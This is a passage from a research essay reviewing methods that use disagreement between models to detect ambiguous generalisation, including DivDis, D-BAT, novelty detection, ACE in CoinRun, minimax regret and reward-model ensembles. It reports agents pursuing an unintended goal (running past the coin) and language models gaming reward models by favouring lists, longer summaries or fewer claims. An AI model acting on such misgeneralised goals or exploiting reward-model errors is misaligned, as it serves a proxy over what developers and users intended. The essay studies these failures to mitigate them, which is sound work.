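*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues less formally. It expects everyday perceptual concepts such as "dog" and "chair" to stay stable, because the best way to recognise a dog may always be by the features people use. It expects the concepts of basic physics to change, as they have since ancient Greece. It also expects advanced systems to invent many specialised concepts, like the pawn in chess, which makes sense only to someone who understands the game. These predictions partly contradict the commenter on Wentworth's earlier essay who expected the most overlap on predictive concepts such as the electron.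 The theory of natural latents suggests that both could be partly right, because a new physics may replace the old account of what exists and still determine the quantities that made the old predictions work.

It is much less clear whether human values are natural latents. In forum discussions, Wentworth separates the things people value, such as trees and other people, from the values themselves. He put the probability that the things people value are natural abstractions at about 70%, and later at no less than 85%. He is agnostic about whether the values themselves are.

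There is a reasonable case that human values are natural latents. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, and Wentworth and Lorell infer that they must already have narrowed down the possible meanings. People also learn what others care about without a formal definition. Evidence about human values is plentiful and repetitive, so a reader of either half of a large library could learn that people avoid pain and love their children. Representing what people value would also greatly help a system predict their behaviour, even if those values would look arbitrary to an alien. The visual guide to natural latents gives Victorian politeness as an example of a less natural concept, because someone unfamiliar with the culture would not grasp it from a few examples. But either half of a collection of Victorian novels might reveal it, so a concept that depends on one society can still be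 close to a natural latent in that society's records.

The objection is that redundancy would preserve only what can be learned from each part of the data. A model could learn from either half of the library that cruelty is wrong. But both halves would contain arguments for utilitarianism and for strict moral rules, and a model could learn each system accurately without learning which should decide an extreme case. People may also share an abstract rule, such as preferring good outcomes to bad ones, and still disagree completely about which outcomes are good. Finally, a limited mind has to leave things out of its summaries, so what it keeps may depend on what it wants.

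Together these arguments make it likely that the things people value will carry over, and plausible that ordinary moral judgements will too. There is much less reason to expect a rule for extreme cases to carry over. Alexander reports that his moral intuitions endorse several rules at once, which agree in ordinary cases but diverge in extreme ones, so every answer to an extreme case seems wrong to him. If most people are like this, more data about them would not show how they want extreme cases decided, because they have not yet formed a view.

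## Methods that use disagreement between models

When people have a settled view about a new case, disagreement between models can show developers which question to ask those people. Suppose a model learns to sort objects into boxes A and B. In its training data, every red object is round and belongs in A, and every blue object is square and belongs in B. A colour rule and a shape rule fit these data equally well, and no number of further examples of the same two kinds would distinguish them. But the colour rule puts a red square in A and the shape rule puts it in B, so one label from somebody who knows the right answer would show which of the two rules is correct.

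"Red" and "round" are not the only rules that fit, however:

| Rule for box A | Red round | Blue square | Red square | Blue round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A | B | A | B |
| Round | A | B | B | A |
| Red and round | A | B | B | B |
| Red or round | A | B | A | A |

If all four are candidates, a label for the red square rules out two, and a label for a blue circle rules out one more. A well-chosen yes-or-no label can halve the number of candidates, so twenty labels could in principle narrow about a million rules to one. Finding the candidates is harder, because ordinary training produces one rule at a time and may keep favouring the same one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the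 gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed colour rather than shape.

### DivDis

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, designed a method called DivDis that produces the candidates deliberately. It uses one network with several heads, or final layers, each of which gives its own answer. Developers supply labelled training data and a set of unlabelled inputs from the conditions in which the model will work. Training then minimises

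Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ), p(y))

L(fᵢ) is the usual penalty for head i's wrong answers on the labelled data. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled inputs, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The sum runs over all pairs of heads. The last term keeps each head's overall mix of answers, p(ŷᵢ), close to an expected mix, p(y). Without it, a head could become independent of the others by giving every unlabelled input the same answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

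Lee and colleagues ask for independence instead of maximum disagreement because a head could disagree with the colour rule on every unlabelled object by reversing it, while still relying on colour. Mutual information measures this dependence. If the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of the four kinds of object, the colour rule and its reverse share one bit of information, the same as two copies of the colour rule. "Red" and "red and round" share 0.31 bits, and "red" and "round" are the only pair in the table that share none.

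The result depends on the mix of unlabelled objects. If 90% of them were red and round or blue and square, the rules "red" and "round" would agree on those objects and share about 0.53 bits of mutual information, so the penalty could push the heads away from the two rules the developers want. The method therefore suits unlabelled data that often break the pattern in the training data.

To choose a head, the developers rank the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, obtain labels for the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels, though in one test a single label was enough. They also showed that a person can sometimes choose without new labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head relies on.

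In the strictest test of DivDis, every waterbird in the training photographs appeared against water and every landbird against land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble, meaning models trained for the same task and consulted together. Using the same kind of labels to choose between the ordinary models raised the score only to 36.0%, presumably because both models had learned the background and neither was a good candidate.

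DivDis was 90.4% accurate on tissue slides from a new hospital, while the best of five other methods that used unlabelled slides reached 86.7%. It did less well on photographs of celebrities, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. Another method reached 81.1% when its developers could tune it using group labels, but only 40.6% when they could not.

### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, published a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains complete models one after another. The first model, h₁, learns in the ordinary way. The second, h₂, minimises

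L(h₂) + α · A(h₁, h₂)

where L(h₂) is the penalty for wrong answers on the training data, α is a weight, and A is the average, over a set of unlabelled unfamiliar inputs x, of

−log [ p₁(0 | x) p₂(1 | x) + p₁(1 | x) p₂(0 | x) ]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If h₁ and h₂ both give a red square a 95% probability of belonging in A, the probability of disagreement is 0.095 and the penalty is 2.35. If h₂ instead gives A only 5%, the probability of disagreement rises to 0.905 and the penalty falls to 0.10.

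The method follows from a worst-case argument. If some rule is right on both the training data and the new inputs, then h₁'s error on the new inputs cannot exceed its disagreement with whichever rule differs from it most on those inputs while still fitting the training data. Looking for that rule gives developers an estimate of how wrong h₁ could be, as well as a second candidate. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the method works in the colour and shape example. If h₁ has learned colour, and the unfamiliar set is half red squares and half blue circles, the best h₂ relies on shape alone.

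The D-BAT experiments included images made by joining a handwritten digit to a picture of clothing or a vehicle. In training, both halves predicted the label, but in the test only the picture did. The D-BAT results are for the better of two models. The researchers ran the method once with unlabelled inputs from the test distribution and once with other unfamiliar inputs, such as digits joined to pictures of frogs and cats.

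| Test data | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled test inputs | D-BAT, other unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The method was less effective when the unfamiliar inputs differed from the test inputs, and on the vehicles it lost about two thirds of its benefit. On natural photographs with weaker false cues, the gains were small even when the method used test inputs, from 86.0% to 88.7% on the standard set of waterbirds and landbirds and from 50.4% to 51.1% on a set of household and office objects.

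Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a poor choice of unfamiliar inputs can introduce a new shortcut. If the unfamiliar inputs are easy to tell apart from the training data, h₂ can satisfy the objective without using shape, by keeping h₁'s colour rule on the training data and reversing it everywhere else. This rule resembles Goodman's "grue" because it changes exactly where the evidence stops.

### Disagreement on the hardest training examples

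DivDis and D-BAT both require a separate set of unfamiliar inputs. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, removed this requirement by encouraging models to disagree on the training examples they find hardest. They kept D-BAT's penalty for agreement and multiplied it, for each example n, by the weight

αₙ = ℓₙ / (average ℓ)²

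where ℓₙ is the ensemble's loss on the example and the average covers the current batch. Early in training, the average loss might be 2, so an example with twice that loss gets a weight of 1. Later the average might be 0.5, and an example with twice that loss gets a weight of 4. The pressure to disagree therefore falls mainly on hard examples, and it grows as the ensemble becomes reliable enough to identify them. To save computation, the method compares only one random pair of models at each step.

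The researchers applied this method to ImageNet, starting from a pretrained network and changing only its last two layers. On a test set of artistic and other unusual renditions, a single model was right 44.7% of the time. Averaging the predictions of five models trained with the new method gave 48.7%, and averaging fifty gave 53.8%. Ordinary ensembles with varied training settings scored 46.5% and 48.5%. The researchers' versions of DivDis and D-BAT, with five models each, scored 41.8% and 45.2%, even though these models were trained to disagree on unlabelled images from the same test set.

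When Rubinstein and colleagues instead picked the single best model for each test set, their method did no better than the best alternatives. This suggests the benefit came mostly from averaging models with different errors, and less from finding one model with a better rule. Hard training examples are also a limited substitute for novel ones. Two road models might disagree about pedestrians in a photograph of a foggy Californian morning, but this would not show how they differ on people covered in volcanic ash.

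### Detecting novel cases

Developers can also use disagreement to flag novel inputs, without working out which model is right. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, imagine a hospital that wants to find new diseases among a week's X-rays. Their method starts with several copies of a trained classifier. Each copy trains further on the original labelled data plus the whole unlabelled batch, with every image in the batch given the same arbitrary label. The label differs between copies, so one might train as if the entire batch showed pneumonia and another as if it showed healthy lungs.

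A copy takes a long time to learn the false label of a familiar image, because the label conflicts with many similar images that are correctly labelled. It learns the false label of a novel image quickly, because nothing in the original data contradicts it. The developers stop training after the copies have learned the novel images' false labels but before they learn the familiar ones', when accuracy on held-out familiar images is highest. At that point, the copies disagree on novel images but still agree on familiar ones. If training stops too early, the copies still agree on some novel images and miss them, while training for too long makes them disagree on familiar images too, which causes false alarms.

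Țifrea and colleagues tested this by treating five CIFAR-10 categories as familiar and the other five as novel. The disagreement score ranked a random novel image above a random familiar one 89% of the time, compared with 80% for an ordinary ensemble. At a setting that caught 95% of the novel images, the method also wrongly flagged 43% of the familiar ones. The novel categories made up half of the unlabelled batch in these experiments, a much larger share than most new diseases would have in a week's X-rays. However, the researchers report that the method also works with far fewer novel images.

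The models trained by Rubinstein and colleagues can also detect unfamiliar inputs, but the best settings for detection may make them poor classifiers. The version that best detected slightly corrupted photographs classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. A version with milder settings classified 82.9% correctly and detected nature photographs from outside ImageNet's categories with a score of 0.977, only slightly above the 0.958 of a single model.

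### Goals in CoinRun

The methods so far concern labels, but the same ambiguity can affect an agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and pits, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward.

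They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. They consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm.

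The behaviour was consistent across random seeds. A developer comparing several trained agents would have found that they agreed on the training levels and on the new ones, where they all ran past the coin, so an ordinary ensemble would have given little or no warning. The agents pursued the coin much more often when as few as 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the agent's goal in *CoinRun* without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their algorithm, ACE, is meant to perform concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept learned on familiar cases to cases where the features that usually identify it no longer occur together. The agent first trained on the ordinary levels and recorded which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins. ACE compared the images from the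 two sets of levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for reaching the coin.

The algorithm can then show a person one typical high-scoring image for each candidate. The person's choice gives one bit of information, as the label for the red square did. The agent trained further in the new levels with the chosen function as its reward. The researchers also built a "prudent" agent that received no human choice and tried to maximise the average of the two candidates.

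| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: always move right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row is high because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. The standard agent did only 3.63 points better than the first row, which could reflect its skill at avoiding monsters. ACE with a human choice did 16.20 points better than the first row. Armstrong and colleagues also show a level in which the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever and the ACE agent turns back for the coin.

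This is good evidence that the ACE agent's goal changed, but weak evidence about how widely the method works. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how it generates its candidates or how often it would miss the right one. The ACE agent also had extra practice in the new levels, which may account for some of its advantage. In CoinRun, the designers also knew in advance that there were two plausible goals.

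### Training on levels that tell the goals apart

Developers can train on levels in which the two goals diverge, if they can produce such levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studied how many of these levels training requires. In one task, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner still earns at least 99% of the maximum average reward. Standard training maximises that average, so it only weakly favours a mouse that finds the cheese wherever it is.

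The alternative is to look at regret, the gap between what an agent earns in a level and what the best possible agent would earn there:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V(π, θ) is the expected reward of behaviour π in level θ, and the maximum runs over all possible behaviours π′. The mouse that runs to the corner has no regret in most levels but a large regret wherever the cheese is elsewhere. In the researchers' method, a second process keeps selecting levels with high regret for the agent to train on. They prove that an agent which comes within ε of minimising its worst regret also earns within ε of the best possible reward under any mix of the same levels.

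In two of the three experimental tasks, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough. Regret-based methods usually needed fewer such levels. In the cheese task, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner. They failed in some other cases, especially in a more complex task with keys and chests, where the algorithm could not reliably estimate the best possible reward.

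The guarantee covers only levels that the selection process can reach. When no training level separated the goals, the most flexible method still succeeded, but only if its random edits could create a level that did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, though they acknowledge that designers may specify it badly there. ACE avoids this assumption by asking a person, but it must first find the right candidate.

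### Reward models

Developers of language models face a larger version of the CoinRun problem. They often train a reward model on human comparisons between answers, then use its scores to choose or reinforce a language model's outputs. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) examined whether reward models that agree on familiar comparisons also agree on the outputs they are used to select.

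For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models, using five fine-tuning seeds for each of five pretraining seeds. The models' accuracies on held-out comparisons were nearly the same. In a summarisation task, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then used one reward model to select the highest-scoring of several outputs, and scored that output with the others. Models with a different pretraining seed scored it much lower than the model that had selected it. Two models with different pretraining seeds gave their top scores to different outputs in a set of 16 more than half the time, at every size tested.

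Small differences between reward models matter more when one model's scores are used to select outputs. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an output plus an error, and that both vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs then has an average score of about 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. A second model with independent errors would give the same output about 1.25 on average, which shows that the first score was too high. If the two models shared all their errors, the second would also give it 2.5, and nobody could detect the error by comparing them.

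Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models selected better summaries than single reward models did. They compared the summaries selected using their largest reward models with those of the original language model. The selected summary was judged better 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with five that had different pretraining seeds. The judge was a bigger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may have inflated all three figures, but a separate language model also favoured the ensembles.

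Some errors remained in every ensemble. An assistant trained to score well on helpfulness began giving about 50% of its answers as lists, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made them shorter and left fewer numbers in them, because summaries with fewer claims contain fewer errors.

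Shared pretraining explains part of this, since models with the same pretraining seed were the most likely to overrate each other's choices. But ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds shared these errors too. Those members still had the same architecture, pretraining text and human comparisons, any of which could be the cause. Language models from different companies also share many errors, so using models from several companies might not solve the problem.

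A later study, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used the disagreement directly in training. The researchers trained ten reward models with identical settings and found that they gave the same answer widely varying scores. They then trained language models with the objective

average score − σ² · log(π / π₀)

where σ² is the variance of the scores, π is the probability that the language model now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before. The model pays more for moving towards answers on which the reward models disagree. The researchers trained 80 copies of GPT-2 with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary one. The share that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%, while the average quality was statistically the same.

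Banerjee and colleagues' method therefore reduces the risk of an unlucky result, but it cannot remove an error that all the models share. If all ten models overrate lists equally, the variance σ² is zero and the penalty disappears.

### Objections

One objection is that forcing models to disagree may find functions that ordinary training would never return. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes a related problem with methods that force models to be sensitive to different changes in their inputs. The number of models that meet this requirement grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, but many of them differ only on images that would never occur, such as photographs with a few isolated pixels altered. Teney et al. therefore add a penalty that keeps the models sensitive to the kinds of variation found in natural images.

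Even with such a restriction, a forced disagreement shows what the training data allow, not how a normally trained model will behave. If D-BAT finds a road model that fits every Californian photograph but treats all snow-covered people as road signs, that is a poor reason to distrust a normally trained model. It does justify labelling a few pictures of people in snow, which takes little work. Trusting a model because ordinary retraining reveals no disagreement can be a more serious mistake. In CoinRun, the retrained agents agreed because they had all learned the same shortcut, and only a method that looked for another goal could reveal that one existed.

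Most of these methods need examples of the novel inputs. DivDis needs unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, ACE explored 50 of the new levels, and the X-ray method needs a batch that already contains the new disease. D-BAT can use other unfamiliar inputs, with some loss of accuracy. Like the forecasts from agreement lines, these methods are therefore less useful when no examples of the novel inputs have been collected.

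The methods also need someone who can label the disputed cases, because accuracy on familiar data cannot rank the candidate models. A person can easily say that the coin matters rather than the wall. But for an extreme moral case on which people have no settled view, disagreement between models would identify the question without helping to answer it.

A third difficulty is that a model can mishandle cases even when its ensemble agrees. Suppose a model mishandles 10% of new cases, and its ensemble disagrees on 60% of those and 5% of the rest. The chance that a case is mishandled is then 57% if the models disagree and 4.5% if they agree. If shared errors mean that the ensemble disagrees on only 20% of the mishandled cases, the chance after agreement is 8.6%, only slightly below the original 10%. Developers would need labelled novel cases to know which situation they were in.

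### Consequences for premise 2

Two accurate models that agree on familiar inputs but disagree on shifted ones are a counterexample to premise 2, and the DivDis and D-BAT experiments with birds and digits show that such pairs exist for realistic networks. These experiments do not measure how often ordinary models diverge, because the researchers chose data in which a false cue perfectly predicted the label and then searched for disagreement.

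The reward models are stronger evidence against the premise because nobody forced them to disagree. They had nearly equal accuracy on familiar comparisons but differed when selecting outputs, which is what developers train them for. The gap between models with different pretraining seeds persisted at larger sizes, although the largest model had only three billion parameters.

A search may find no useful second rule because few or no such rules fit the data, which would support premise 2, or because the search was too weak. Either could explain the small gains on household and office objects. Developers can test the search by adding a known false cue to the training data, as the researchers did with digits, and checking whether the method finds the alternative rule. If the method passes this test but finds no second rule in the original data, that gives some support to premise 2 for the kinds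 of shift it searched.

The CoinRun agents satisfy premise 2 almost perfectly. They behaved alike on both the training levels and the new ones, and they shared a goal that their designers did not intend.
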